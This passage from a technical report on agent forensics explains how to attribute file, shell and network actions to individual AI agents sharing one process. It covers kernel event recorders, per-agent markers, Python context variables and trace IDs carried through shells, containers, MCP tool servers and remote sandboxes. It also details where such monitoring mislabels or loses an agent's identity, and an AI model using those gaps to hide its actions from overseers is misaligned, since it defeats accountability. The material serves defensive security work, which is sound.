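| AgentSight | Can match B's response if the file name is distinctive | Can match B's response through the command that started 4107 | Doesn't follow 4200, which is not a child of 4100 |
| AgentLoupe | Uses the thread's current label, which may be another agent's | Uses the label that 4107 inherited, which may be another agent's | Can pass a label through the socket, with the same risk |
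| Agent-Warden | Identifies an agent's process, not B | Identifies work connected to an agent, not B | Doesn't follow the socket |
| *ExecWeave* | Leaves A, B and C as candidates | Can name B if 4107 alone fits the command | Doesn't follow 4200 as part of the run |

The write to `out.patch` is the easiest of the three to attribute because B's command started a new process. An observer who matches that process to the right tool call can attribute all its later work to B. For the read of `notes.txt`, the observer has to identify the agent at the moment of the system call, because process 4100 was already running and kept serving all three agents.

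Agent IDs in model traffic would help AgentSight's approach most. If B's request contained an ID and only B's response named `notes.txt`, an observer could connect the file to B rather than to an unnamed conversation. AgentLoupe could store the same ID beside its label, but another agent's prompt could still replace the label before B acted.

### Separating sessions before they run

An observer can more easily tell which agent acted if each session runs in its own container. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, attached a separate system-call recorder to each container's first process and followed its descendants. In ten trials with three concurrent sessions, the recorders captured 8,240 events, and none appeared in another session's log.

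This method doesn't separate agents within a session. If A, B and C all ran in one container, their events would appear in one log. King and colleagues also exclude three arrangements from the method's scope: agents that start on a shared machine without a container or similar wrapper, long-running agent services that were already active when recording began, and agents built into code editors or desktop applications.

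A log of the whole session can still be enough to detect an attack. King and colleagues collected 4,047 sessions and tested detectors on types of attack absent from the training data. They measured how well each detector ranked successful attacks above other sessions, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector TabPFN scored 0.63 with the application's record alone, 0.78 with kernel events alone and 0.87 with both. But the detectors score whole sessions, so if one correctly flagged a session that contained A, B and C, the investigator would still have three agents to consider.

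## What must the application record to close the gap?

The program that hosts the agents already has the names missing from the kernel's record. To close the gap, it must log those names and a few related facts in a form that an analyst can join to kernel events. Under the survival test, a field belongs in the log if omitting it would let two histories leave the same records even though they differ on something investigators need to know.

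### Five fields

| Field | Fact it restores | Possible confusion without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent instance ID | Which agent opened `config.env` | B and C could swap places |
| Parent instance and delegation event | That A delegated to B | The host program could have started B itself |
| Tool-call ID and model-request ID | Which model response led to an action | Any of B's earlier responses could have requested the shell |
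| Hosting interval: process, thread, start and end | Which agents could have acted in a process at a given time | An unlisted agent could have been running |
| Run number | Which continuation of a saved agent acted | Two processes could both have resumed B |

The ID has to belong to one running agent, because a role name such as `researcher` doesn't distinguish two researchers working for the same orchestrator.

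The application must record every hand-off of information between agents, with its sender, receiver and time. Hand-offs include delegations, a sub-agent's final report to the agent that delegated to it, and messages from a sub-agent to any other agent. If the application logs only delegations, an analyst may wrongly clear an agent that learned a file's contents from a sub-agent's report.

The tool-call and model-request IDs connect a kernel event to the application trace and help identify which agents had the contents of `config.env` in their context. If C's tool call read the file, the program normally adds the result to C's history and sends it with C's next model request. B could get the text from C only through a hand-off, so if the log is missing a hand-off, it may not show that B received the text. The IDs can't show whether the text influenced what the model did next.

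Linux reuses process numbers, so the hosting interval should identify a process by its number and start time. It should also include the thread, because a process can run B on one thread and C on another at the same time.

The run number distinguishes the runs of an agent that outlives its process. Claude Code keeps a subagent's ID when it resumes the subagent in a new process, so the ID alone doesn't separate the two runs. If the run number is a counter, it also reveals gaps, such as a log that has runs 1 and 3 of an agent but not run 2. But two processes that resume the same saved conversation at once could both use the number 2. A random run ID avoids this but doesn't reveal gaps.

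*Agent libOS* keeps much of this information for each of its agent processes, including an identifier, a status, a list of children and a queue of messages. Its runtime also saves a record of each intended operation before sending it to an outside provider. If the program crashes before a result arrives, the outcome stays "unknown" until there is evidence of what happened. An agent host can do the same by logging the start of each action before performing it, and by treating the outcome as unknown if no end is logged.

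The list leaves out prompts, model names and tool arguments. They help explain why an agent acted, but an analyst can use the IDs to find them in the application trace. Leaving them out also keeps private text out of the security log.

### The constructed run with its records

The host program in the constructed run could log the following, with times in seconds and invented IDs:

```text
  0.900  start   agent=A run=1 process=4100/0.000 thread=4100
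  0.950  start   agent=B run=1 parent=A delegation=d1
                 process=4100/0.000 thread=4100
  0.950  start   agent=C run=1 parent=A delegation=d2
                 process=4100/0.000 thread=4100
  1.209  active  agent=B request=m1 call=t1   (read notes.txt)
  1.215  active  agent=C request=m2 call=t2   (read config.env)
  1.479  active  agent=B request=m3 call=t3   (tool server)
  1.489  active  agent=C request=m4 call=t4   (tool server)
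  1.895  active  agent=B request=m5 call=t5   (shell)
  2.045  active  agent=C request=m6 call=t6   (sandbox)
 60.000  end     agent=A run=1                (same for B and C)
300.000  start   agent=B run=2 parent=A
                 process=5310/299.000 thread=5310
```

The value `4100/0.000` combines the process number with its start time. The notes in parentheses are not part of the log. The `active` lines are marker events that record which agent is now executing. An analyst attributes an event in process 4100 to the agent named in the latest marker before it from the same thread. The file read at 1.210 seconds is therefore B's, and the one at 1.216 is C's. Attributing all eight events that B and C caused in that process this way reduces the missing information from 12.7 bits to zero.

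Process 4107 needs no markers. B was active when 4100 started it, so its parent link leads to B. The redrawn graph has agents where it used to have process 4100:

```text
A --delegates--> B
A --delegates--> C

notes.txt   --> B --> shell 4107 --> out.patch
                B --> tool server 4200

config.env  --> C --> tool server 4200
                C --> sandbox 203.0.113.20
```

A backward search from `out.patch` now reaches the shell, B, `notes.txt` and A, but not `config.env`. The list of events omits the tool server's replies, though. C sent data to the server (process 4200) at 1.490 seconds. If the server replied to B after that, the full graph would contain a path from `config.env` through C, the server and B to the patch. That path may well be false, but only markers in the server could remove it.

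### Where to emit the markers

One option is to emit a marker every time the program switches agents. Suppose a variable called `current_agent` holds the ID of the agent now running, and the program can call a function whenever that value changes:

```python
def on_switch():
    agent = current_agent.get(HOST)      # HOST = no agent
    if agent != last_marked.agent:       # one value per thread
        emit("active", agent)
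        last_marked.agent = agent
```

Every later system call on that thread belongs to this agent until the next marker. The alternative is to emit markers only around actions with outside effects, which usually means around tool calls:

```python
async def run_tool(call):
    agent = current_agent.get(HOST)
    emit("begin", agent, call.id)
    try:
        return await call.execute()      # other agents may run here
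    finally:
        emit("end", agent, call.id)
```

The second version is easier to add, since most frameworks run all tool calls through one function. Its weakness is that C can run while B is suspended at the `await`, so the two calls overlap. If both replies from the tool server arrive after 1.490 seconds and B's shell call stays open until the shell exits at 2.310, then C's message to the tool server, its connection to the sandbox and the request it sends there all fall inside both agents' calls. The markers identify the agent for five of the eight events and leave {B, C} as candidates for the other three, so 3 bits are missing. Tool arguments may settle some of these, since only C's call contained the sandbox's address.

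Tool-call markers also miss actions outside any tool call. If the host program saves C's history to disk, that write either has no label or, if B has a tool call open at the time, is wrongly attributed to B.

As a compromise, the application can keep `current_agent` up to date in memory but emit a marker only just before an outside effect. In Python, the marker could come from an audit hook, a function that the interpreter calls before certain sensitive operations. Python's documented audit events include opening a file, connecting a socket and starting a subprocess, but not an ordinary `send` on an existing connection. In the constructed run, the hook would emit a marker for B when B connects to the tool server at 1.480 seconds. It would emit nothing when C sends data over the same connection 10 milliseconds later, so the analyst would attribute C's message to B.

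| Marker placement | Right agent | Two candidates | Wrong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every switch | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Start and end of each tool call | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Python audit hook | 7 | 0 | 1 |

The audit hook identifies more agents correctly than the tool-call markers do, but its one error is worse than an ambiguity because it cannot be detected from the log.

Switch markers produce far more records. Suppose 20 agents each receive a streamed model response in 50 pieces a second and make one tool call every 10 seconds, and that each marker takes 2 microseconds and 100 bytes. Each piece wakes an agent, which requires one marker for the agent and one for the return to the host program.

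| | Switch markers | Tool-call markers |
|---|---|---|
| Markers per second | 2,000 | 4 |
| Processor time | 0.4% of one core | 0.0008% of one core |
| Log per day | 17 GB | 35 MB |

Recording takes little processor time either way, but switch markers make the log 500 times larger. Most of those markers would also be useless, because an agent makes no system call when it adds text to its history. Ma and colleagues found the same waste in BEEP, and MPI skips most such markers.

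If the recorder drops a switch marker, the analyst attributes everything up to the next marker to the wrong agent. Numbering the markers lets the analyst detect the loss. Buffering can also cause misattribution. If agent B writes a few lines to a shared log file and the program sends them to the kernel during agent C's turn, the write looks like C's. When one HTTP/2 `write` carries data from both agents, no single marker can identify its source correctly.

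### How Python carries an agent's ID

Python's context variables can serve as `current_agent`. A context variable looks like a global variable, but each `asyncio` task sees its own value, and the event loop restores the right set of values whenever it resumes a task. A host program can therefore set the ID once for each agent:

```python
async def run_agent(instance_id, history):
    parent = current_agent.get(None)     # value copied from the creator
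    current_agent.set(instance_id)
    emit("start", instance_id, parent)
    await agent(history)
```

The first line works because a new task starts with a copy of its creator's context. If A's code creates the task, the variable still contains A's ID, which is the value of the parent field. The second line changes only the new task's copy, so A keeps its own ID. If a developer forgets that line, the program attributes all of B's work to A. The parent is also wrong if A puts a job in a queue and a separate scheduler task creates the agent, so the job must include A's ID.

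The ID doesn't reach every worker thread:

| How the program starts the work | Context in the new task or thread |
|---|---|
| `asyncio.create_task` | Copy of the creator's |
| `asyncio.to_thread` | Copy of the caller's |
| `threading.Thread`, ordinary build | Empty |
| `threading.Thread`, free-threaded build | Copy of the caller's |
| `ThreadPoolExecutor`, ordinary build | Empty |
| `ThreadPoolExecutor`, free-threaded build | Depends on which job caused the pool to start the thread |

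The ordinary build of Python has a global lock (the GIL) that lets only one thread run Python code at a time, and the free-threaded build can run without it. The difference in the table comes from the `thread_inherit_context` setting. According to Python's description of the change, this setting is on by default in the free-threaded build and off by default otherwise, and a programmer can also pass a context to a new `Thread` explicitly.

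Thread pools are the worst case. In an ordinary build, a pool thread has no agent ID, so an analyst can see that the label is missing. With inheritance on, a thread that the pool starts for B's job copies B's context and can keep that context while running C's job later. The label then looks valid but names the wrong agent, and the same error could occur in AgentLoupe's labels. A contributor to Python's discussion forum, in *Make `ThreadPoolExecutor` propagate context at `submit()` time*, calls the pool's behaviour the least predictable of any concurrency tool in the standard library and proposes copying the context when the program submits a job. A related proposal, *Enabling thread_inherit_context and context_aware_warnings by default on both builds*, would extend inheritance to ordinary builds, which could replace missing labels with wrong ones unless the pool also copies the context at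 submission.

Developers can already avoid the problem by running each job in its own copy of the context, with `pool.submit(copy_context().run, job)`. This does by hand what MPI's delegators do. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for traces and other monitoring data. Its beta package, *Thread context propagation support for OpenTelemetry*, carries OpenTelemetry's context across Python threads.

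A context variable can also give the wrong agent's ID when agents share a connection pool. The standard `asyncio` code runs the function that reads from a connection in a copy of the context that was active when the program registered the function. If B opened a connection that C now uses, the system call that receives the reply to C's request may carry B's ID. Some networking libraries avoid this error by registering the function again for each read.

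Python 3.14 made switches easier to detect. Python's *Add C api to have contextvar enter/exit callbacks* let native code register a function that the interpreter calls when a thread's current context changes. According to a later change to Python's source code, the interpreter calls this function after the thread has left the old context, so a marker emitted by the function precedes the next agent's first system call. Older versions require modifying the running interpreter. PyO3, a library for writing Python extensions in Rust, supports these callbacks only for ordinary builds of Python 3.14 and later.

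### Looking at Python's tasks from outside

Python 3.14 also added commands that list the tasks in another running process. `python -m asyncio ps 4100` prints each task's name, the coroutines it is paused in and the tasks waiting for it, and `pstree` shows the same relations as a tree. If the developer named the tasks after their agents, an investigator could see from the list which agents share process 4100. The tree may also show which agent delegated to which, as long as the parent is waiting for the child.

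These commands read the process's memory, so they need permission to do so and work only while the process is alive. They also produce only a snapshot, so someone would have had to run one at 1.210 seconds to learn which agent opened `notes.txt` at that moment. Python identifies a task in the list by its memory address, which a later task can reuse.

Another tool, OpenTelemetry eBPF Instrumentation (OBI), follows tasks continuously, tracing requests through programs without changes to their code. According to OpenTelemetry's *Distributed traces with OBI*, it can follow a request through `asyncio` tasks in ordinary 64-bit builds of Python 3.9 to 3.14, but not in free-threaded builds. None of the four agent monitors described earlier follows switches between coroutines. If each agent in a server handles its own incoming request, OBI may be able to separate them without help from the application.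 It would have little basis for separating A, B and C in the constructed run, because all three began from one command and no incoming request distinguishes them.

### How a marker reaches the kernel's record

BEEP and MPI emit each marker as a special system call. Any recorder that logs the call receives the marker in order with the thread's other calls, and the program needs no special privileges. But every marker is a log entry, so a program that emits one at each switch generates the full 17 GB of log data a day estimated above.

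A user-space trace point is a marked place in a program where an eBPF program can attach and read the values passed to it. It adds almost no overhead when nothing is attached. When a recorder is attached, each pass through the trace point enters the kernel, so the overhead is closer to that of a system call. The recorder must also be set up in advance to use the trace point.

In the third route, the program keeps the current ID in an eBPF map and the recorder looks it up whenever an event occurs, so there is no need to log each switch. Anand's *Auditing MCP Tool Calls at the Kernel Level* applies this to tool servers. The server stores its process number and the ID of the request it is handling in the map, and each child process inherits the entry. A shell that the server starts, and anything the shell starts, then carries the request's ID automatically.

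Anand notes that one server may handle requests from hundreds of models at once. A map with one entry per process can hold only the latest request, so it can mislabel work, as AgentLoupe's thread labels can. With coroutines, even a map with one entry per thread would need an update at every coroutine switch, and each update is a system call. Anand also presents the design as needing no changes to the server, but something has to write the entry when a request begins.

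The fourth route uses thread-local data, a small area of memory that belongs to one thread. The application writes the current agent's ID there each time it switches agents, without making a system call. When the thread later calls `openat`, the recorder's eBPF program runs on that same thread, reads the ID and adds it to the event. The log needs no markers, but each entry is slightly longer. Because each event carries its own label, a dropped event doesn't cause errors in the events that follow.

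OpenTelemetry has been standardizing this route for a different purpose, connecting performance profiles to traces. *OTEP* 4947 (scottgerring, 2026) describes how a program publishes the current trace ID, the ID of the current span (one timed operation in the trace) and any custom attributes whenever a request's context is attached to a thread or detached from it. A companion proposal, *OTEP* 4719 (ivoanjo, 2025), covers facts about the whole process, which the program publishes once in a memory region that outside tools can find. The program also stores attribute names there and refers to them by number to keep the thread's record small. An agent host could publish `agent`, `run` and `call` as custom attributes.

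Many tracing systems keep only a sample of their traces, which is acceptable for performance work but would leave gaps in an investigation. The program avoids this by publishing the thread data even for operations that the tracing software does not keep.

Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that OpenTelemetry merged the process proposal in April 2026 and the thread proposal in July, and that OpenTelemetry's eBPF profiler supported thread context for three languages by October. Support in the libraries that applications use is optional, because some language runtimes can't report context switches without high overhead. OpenTelemetry expects full support for Python through a native library, but not for Go or Node.js, where outside tools will probably read the runtime's internal data instead. Agent hosts written in JavaScript therefore depend on a separate method.

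A profiler samples what a program is doing, so it does not record every file the program opens. The closest published work to a provenance recorder is a change to Datadog's eBPF security module that was still in progress in April 2026. The change reads the same thread data and attaches the trace and span IDs to security events. It initially covers only 64-bit x86 processors. Because it reads only those two IDs and not custom attributes, an analyst would still have to look up the span in the application trace to find the agent.

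An agent host can combine the routes. Starts, ends and hand-offs are rare and must each be recorded permanently, so ordinary log entries suit them. Thread-local data is better for tracking the current agent, which changes thousands of times a second and matters only when a system call occurs.

### Existing vocabularies

A host program doesn't have to invent names for all five fields. *Layering in Provenance Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy et al., 2009) describes PASSv2, a modified Linux system that let applications add their own records to the kernel's provenance graph. An application calls `pass_mkobj` to create a node for something the kernel can't see, such as a browser session, and `pass_write` to store data together with records of where it came from. After a restart, it can call `pass_reviveobj` to keep using an old node, which is what a resumed agent needs. `pass_freeze` starts a new version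 of a node and could mark a new run. The design fits agents well, but it depends on a research kernel from the Linux 2.6 period.

W3C PROV, a standard the World Wide Web Consortium adopted in 2013, defines a vocabulary for provenance records but does not include software to capture them. It describes entities (such as files), activities, and agents, which can be people, organizations or software. Its relation `actedOnBehalfOf` expresses delegation. PROV-AGENT, by Souza and colleagues (2025), extends PROV with types for AI agents, tool calls, model calls, prompts and responses.

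OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are closest to what agent frameworks already emit. They define spans for invoking an agent and executing a tool, and attributes such as `gen_ai.agent.id` and `gen_ai.tool.call.id`. The example value for `gen_ai.agent.id` has been the ID of a stored OpenAI assistant, which is a saved configuration. Two running copies of one assistant could share that ID, so the host program has to put an instance ID in that attribute or add another one.

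| Field | PASSv2 | W3C PROV | PROV-AGENT | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent instance ID | Application-created node | Software agent | AI agent | `gen_ai.agent.id`, if unique to the instance |
| Parent and delegation | Custom record | `actedOnBehalfOf` | Same as PROV | Parent span |
| Tool call and model request | Custom record | General activities | Specific types for both | Tool-call ID, response ID and span IDs |
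| Hosting interval | Kernel identifies the process, but intervals need custom records | Times, but no process field | Times and compute node | Span times, with separate process and thread attributes |
| Run number | Node version | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |

A parent span is weaker evidence than `actedOnBehalfOf` because it shows that one operation took place within another, which doesn't necessarily mean that one agent gave another a task. A span also doesn't cover a message between two agents that are already running unless the developer adds a link.

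The OpenTelemetry names may still change. Greptime (2026) reports that the conventions for generative AI and MCP were still marked "Development" in May 2026, and that nearly every recent release had altered them. One release replaced the attribute for the model provider, and another separated invocations of remote agents from invocations of agents in the same process. The separation is useful here because the label can show that two agents share a process. Datadog reports that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June. The process conventions are further along and became a release candidate in July.

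The June specification also added context-scoped attributes, which a program sets once and OpenTelemetry copies to every record made in that context. The feature was off by default in the proposal. If a program turned it on, even a network library that has no support for agents could produce spans with B's ID.

Agent frameworks also have to emit the fields. In November 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) described the work for each framework: finding places to attach the instrumentation, mapping the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result, and maintaining it as the framework changes.

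## How can an agent's identity follow its work into other processes and services?

Markers in the log let an analyst tell which agent process 4100 was running at each moment. But much of agent B's work happens outside that process, in a shell, a container or a tool server, or on another company's machine, none of which receives B's name automatically. Context propagation means passing an identifier along with a request or to a child process, so that investigators can later join records made in different places. Web engineers use it to follow one customer's request through many services, and agent software has largely adopted their format.

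### The trace header, field by field

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines an HTTP header called `traceparent`, which a program adds to the requests it sends:

```text
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

| Field | Length in hexadecimal digits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version (`00`) | 2 | The version of the format |
| Trace ID (`4bf9…`) | 32 | The whole trace, meaning everything that followed from one original request |
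| Parent ID (`00f0…`) | 16 | The caller's own ID for this particular request |
| Flags (`01`) | 2 | Options, of which this version defines one: whether the caller may have recorded the request |

A service that takes part in the trace keeps the trace ID when it makes further requests, but replaces the parent ID with the ID of its own current operation. An investigator can then rebuild the tree of requests by following each parent ID to the operation it identifies. A companion header, `tracestate`, holds up to 32 entries from particular tracing products. A separate format called baggage carries properties that the application defines. Baggage was still a candidate standard in August 2025, according to W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025).

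Neither ID in `traceparent` identifies an agent instance. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, each user prompt in Claude Code normally starts a new trace, and a subagent's operations appear in that trace beneath the tool call that launched the subagent. If the constructed run worked this way, A, B and C would share one trace ID, and B's trace ID would change if B continued after the user's next prompt. The parent ID changes with each of B's operations.

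To identify the agent from the header, an investigator has to find the span (the record of one operation) whose ID matches the header's parent ID, and read the agent's ID there. Claude Code stores `agent_id` and `parent_agent_id` on its spans for model requests and tool calls. Spans from the main session have neither, and spans from an agent it started have only `agent_id`. So if A were the main session, B's spans would contain B's ID but not A's.

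The lookup fails if the span is missing, even if the parent ID is valid. The caller may not have recorded the span, in which case the flags field is normally `00`. Spans can also be lost before they reach storage. Anthropic says that, by default, Claude Code exports spans in batches every five seconds and drops them without reporting an error if it cannot reach the collector. If someone kills the process, the last batch is lost.

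An application can avoid this dependence by sending the agent instance ID itself, as baggage or in its own field. Other companies may receive the value, so a random ID is safer than a descriptive name such as `payroll-reviewer`. W3C forbids personal information in both `traceparent` and `tracestate`.

The carrier depends on where the work goes next:

| Crossing from process 4100 | What carries the ID | Who must cooperate | What remains if the ID is lost |
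|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 4107 | An environment variable | The host program, and any program that starts another | The parent link to 4100 |
| Shell 4107 | A kernel label that children inherit | The recorder, and whichever program sets the label | The parent link to 4100 |
| A container | A variable or label set at launch | The program that launches the container | The container's ID, start time and launch command |
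| Tool server 4200 | A field in each request | The host program and the server | A socket that B and C share |
| Remote sandbox | A request header, and an ID in the response | The host program, any gateway and the remote service | An address, times and byte counts |

### Shell commands

A process's environment is a list of named text values that it receives when it starts and normally passes on to its children. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers*, which now has stable status, sets the rules for sending trace context in these variables. Names become upper case, so `traceparent` becomes `TRACEPARENT`. Under its guidance, the child should read the variable at startup, and a parent with several children should prepare a separate copy of the environment for each.

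The separate copies are essential when agents share a process. A host program could start B's shell like this:

```python
env = dict(os.environ)                 # a copy for this child only
env["TRACEPARENT"] = context_of(call)  # the context of B's tool call
Popen(["/bin/sh", "-c", command], env=env)
```

If the program changed `os.environ` directly, C could overwrite the value just before B's shell started, and everything the shell did would appear to be C's work.

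Most command-line programs ignore `TRACEPARENT` but still pass it to any program they start. A kernel recorder can collect it even if the child process ignores it, because the environment is an argument to `execve`. A recorder that saved `TRACEPARENT` when process 4107 began running `/bin/sh` would connect that process directly to B's shell call in the application trace, without comparing times or command text. The recorder should save only that variable, since environments often contain passwords. OpenTelemetry warns that other processes may be able to read environment variables, so the identifier should not be sensitive.

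Some programs discard the variable. For example, `sudo`, which runs a command as another user, usually resets most of the environment. A kernel label survives this reset. In the design Anand describes for tool servers, a child process inherits its parent's entry in the kernel, whatever happens to its environment. Neither method covers a job that the system's scheduler starts later.

Claude Code sets `TRACEPARENT` to the context of the current tool call for the Bash and PowerShell commands it runs, but only when tracing is on. Anthropic describes tracing as a beta feature that is off by default. Users who send model traffic through their own proxy also have to turn on propagation separately. Claude Code withholds the variables that tell a program where to send its trace data. This doesn't affect a kernel recorder, but an instrumented test suite that received B's context would need its own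 instructions for reporting what it did.

Other agent tools pass context between their own parts. Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing* describes an option in Docker Agent that puts model calls, tool calls and hand-offs between sub-agents into one trace. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* explains how an application built on the Copilot SDK can exchange trace context with the command-line program that runs the agent. In both cases, an investigator still needs the span to tell which agent made a particular call.

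### Containers

The `docker run` command does not copy the caller's environment into the new container, so `TRACEPARENT` stops there unless the launch command includes it:

```text
docker run --env TRACEPARENT --label agent=B test-image
```

The first option copies the variable into the container, where its processes can read it. The second attaches a label that Docker stores outside the container. An investigator who has a container ID from the kernel's control-group data can look up the label, even if the programs inside the container do not support tracing. The lookup works only while Docker has a record of the container, so the host program should log the container ID and agent ID together at launch.

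Both values describe the launch, so they still point to B if the host program later reuses the container for C. The program then has to pass a new variable with each command it runs in the container, using `docker exec --env`.

Sometimes the whole agent runs inside the container. Claude Code reads `TRACEPARENT` from its environment when it runs non-interactively or when an application starts it through Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude Code. Its work then becomes part of the calling application's trace. According to Anthropic, interactive sessions ignore the variable to avoid picking up an unrelated value from a container or automated build.

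A developer can make a similar mistake when building the container image. Anthropic suggests putting telemetry settings in a Dockerfile or a Kubernetes manifest. This works for the collector's address, which is the same for every run. But a trace context written into a Dockerfile would be the same in every container built from it, which would join unrelated agents into one trace.

### A shared tool server

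An environment variable cannot distinguish agent B from agent C at process 4200, because that server started before either agent existed and a process receives its environment only once, when it starts. Each request therefore has to carry its own identifier.

In the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the *Overview* (2026) tells servers not to treat a connection or process as a stand-in for a conversation, because clients may mix unrelated requests on the same connection. It also advises clients against tying the lifetime of a local server process to one task or conversation. Each request must contain any information the server needs about it.

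Extra information goes in a field called `_meta`, where the protocol reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. A request from B could look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": {"path": "style.md"},
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01",
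      "com.example/agent-instance": "B"
    }
  }
}
```

The example leaves out the protocol version and client capabilities, which every request must contain. The last line is an invented field that follows the protocol's naming rules. This field lets the server log the agent's ID without looking up a span.

The request's other fields don't reliably identify the agent. The `id` only has to differ from those of the same client's unanswered requests, so a client can reuse 7 once the earlier request is answered, and another client may be using 7 at the same time. The optional `clientInfo` field gives the client program's name and version, which are the same for B and C. The protocol does not verify this field, and its specification advises against using it for security decisions.

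The trace fields are optional, so both ends need software that handles them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documented the names because some libraries already used them, and a variant such as `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` would have broken the link between different programs' records. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, adds the context to outgoing tool calls. To read it on the server, the framework has to modify private parts of version 1 of the official Python package, but version 2 handles the context itself. MCP's *Server Context* guarantees that the official Ruby package leaves the three fields unchanged. Claude Code sends `traceparent` as an HTTP header on MCP requests that use HTTP, so a server that checks only `_meta` could miss it.

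Receiving the identifier does not change what the kernel records. The server has to link the identifier to its own system calls while it handles the request, using the same kinds of marker or thread-local data as the host program. Wong and Chen mention a similar gap in the monitoring product W&B Weave, which can record the client's and server's MCP operations separately but cannot show them as one sequence unless the software passes context between client and server.

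A server that does all this can also remove the possible false path from `config.env` through the server to B's patch. If the server separates its work by request, its reply to B depends only on what it received and read for B and on anything it keeps between requests, such as a cache.

### Remote services

When C calls the remote sandbox, the host program can put `traceparent` in the request's headers, and the sandbox can log the parent ID beside the tests it runs. The sandbox's operator may instead start a new trace for requests from outside callers. W3C allows this at a trust boundary, mainly for privacy, but asks vendors to keep such restarts to a minimum. After a restart, an investigator can connect the two traces only if the service logged both IDs.

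Many services assign their own ID to each request and return it with the response. If the host program logs this ID with C's name, an investigator can ask the service's operator for the matching log entry, even if the service ignored any identifiers the caller sent.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code uses identifiers in both directions when it connects directly to Anthropic's model service with tracing on:

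- It sends `traceparent`, with the context of that particular model request.
- It sends `x-client-request-id`, a value it generates itself, and records the value for each attempt.
- It records the `request-id` that Anthropic returns.
- It records a returned header called `traceresponse`, which links its own span to a trace on Anthropic's side.

The client-generated ID is useful when a request fails. If the connection breaks before a response arrives, Claude Code never receives the provider's ID, but its own ID may already be in the provider's log. If Claude Code retries, the IDs for the separate attempts show that two entries in that log came from one model call.

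The last of these headers is not part of the 2021 standard, but W3C plans for a later version to include a way to return trace context in responses. Claude Code also does not send `traceparent` to other companies that host its models, so an investigator has to rely on whatever request IDs those companies return.

### Matching pooled connections to requests

Two addresses and two port numbers identify a network connection at a given time. If the connection carries a single request, an investigator can use them to match a local socket event to an entry in the remote log. Host programs often reuse connections, however. Suppose B also calls the sandbox, and the host program sends B's request over the connection that C opened. The records might be as follows, with invented values:

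```text
Local kernel record: process 4100, local port 51544
2.120   send   1,843 bytes
2.400   send     960 bytes

Sandbox log: client port 51544
request   received   parent ID          action
r-81      2.139      b7ad6b7169203331   ran the tests
r-82      2.421      00f067aa0ba902b7   deleted the build cache
```

An investigator wants to know which agent deleted the cache. The port number leads to process 4100, so the candidates are A, B and C. The times suggest that the second send caused the deletion. With HTTP/1.1 this would be fairly good evidence, because a connection normally carries one request at a time, so the requests appear in the same order in both records if neither has gaps. But the investigator would still need to know which agent made the second send.

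HTTP/2 requests can overlap, and a service may log them in the order they finish, so even order is not a reliable way to match local requests to remote entries. If k requests overlap and nothing else distinguishes them, there are k! ways to pair the local requests with the remote entries. That is 2 ways for two requests (1 bit of missing information) and 3,628,800 ways for ten (about 21.8 bits).

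The addresses recorded at the two ends of a connection may not match. A company's proxy or an office router can replace the local address and port with its own. At the other end, a gateway often accepts the connection and opens new ones to the machines behind it, so their logs contain the gateway's address.

A request identifier on both sides solves these problems. To find out who deleted the cache, the investigator would:

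1. Take the parent ID of request `r-82` from the sandbox log.
2. Find the span with that ID in the host program's trace, and read the agent's ID from it. Here, the agent is B.
3. Check the kernel record to confirm that process 4100 sent data to the sandbox, or to the proxy in front of it, at about that time.

The kernel record usually lacks the local copy of the identifier because it is in an encrypted header. Either the host program must log the identifier, or an observer must read it inside the process, the way AgentSight reads model traffic. Wong and Chen accept an exact shared request ID as a way to establish identity across records, and they treat any match without one as weaker.

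### Files break the chain

A request's headers or a new process's environment can carry trace context, but the usual tracing software doesn't attach it to ordinary files. *Agent-Warden*'s test with a renamed file, described earlier, shows the consequence. *Agent-Warden* also ran the test under Langfuse, a platform that collects traces from instrumented applications.

In this test, a monitoring script independently read the renamed file and then wrote to `monitor.log`. Langfuse recorded what the instrumented agent reported, but it did not link the renamed file to the script or the agent to `monitor.log`. *Agent-Warden* recorded both links because its kernel label stayed with the file when the name changed. In one run, a background service read a labelled file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended, and *Agent-Warden* still linked the service to the agent.

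*Agent-Warden* notes that Langfuse can join the records of separate programs if they pass a shared trace context. Nobody had instrumented the monitoring script to do this, so the comparison does not show that Langfuse is defective. But instrumenting every program that might read an agent's files is unrealistic, because any program on the machine can read them, including ones whose developers have never heard of the agent.

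Investigators can instead use the kernel record to link the file to the process that wrote it, and the propagated identifier to link that process to the agent's tool call, so the file itself needs no identifier. If another program reads `out.patch` the next day, a backward search leads from that program to the file and then to process 4107, whose recorded `TRACEPARENT` leads to B's tool call. This works as long as the kernel record covers both the write and the read, which it will not if someone copies the patch to another machine and the program reads it there.

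A program could write the agent's ID into a file's contents or into its extended attributes, which are named values that some file systems store with a file. The `cp` command does not copy extended attributes by default, so they are easy to lose. An ID in the contents survives copying, but adding it changes the file. This is harmless in a report but may break a configuration file.

### What a provider would have to disclose

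For an ordinary model call, the application already has the prompt and the response, so a request ID is enough to find the provider's side of the exchange. More is missing when the provider acts on the agent's behalf, for example by searching the web or running sub-agents on its own servers. To continue the lineage, its log would need to contain:

- **The originating request:** the provider's request ID, with the trace context or agent ID that the caller sent.
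- **The hosted agents:** an ID for each agent instance, its parent, and when it started and ended.
- **Their actions:** the time and target of each tool call, such as the web address or file, and the agent that made it.
- **Their hand-offs:** the sender, receiver and time of each message between agents.
- **Outgoing requests:** the identifiers needed to find the work in another company's log.

The provider would not have to reveal its process numbers, machine names or the text of the messages. The process numbers would be of little use to a customer without access to the provider's kernel records.

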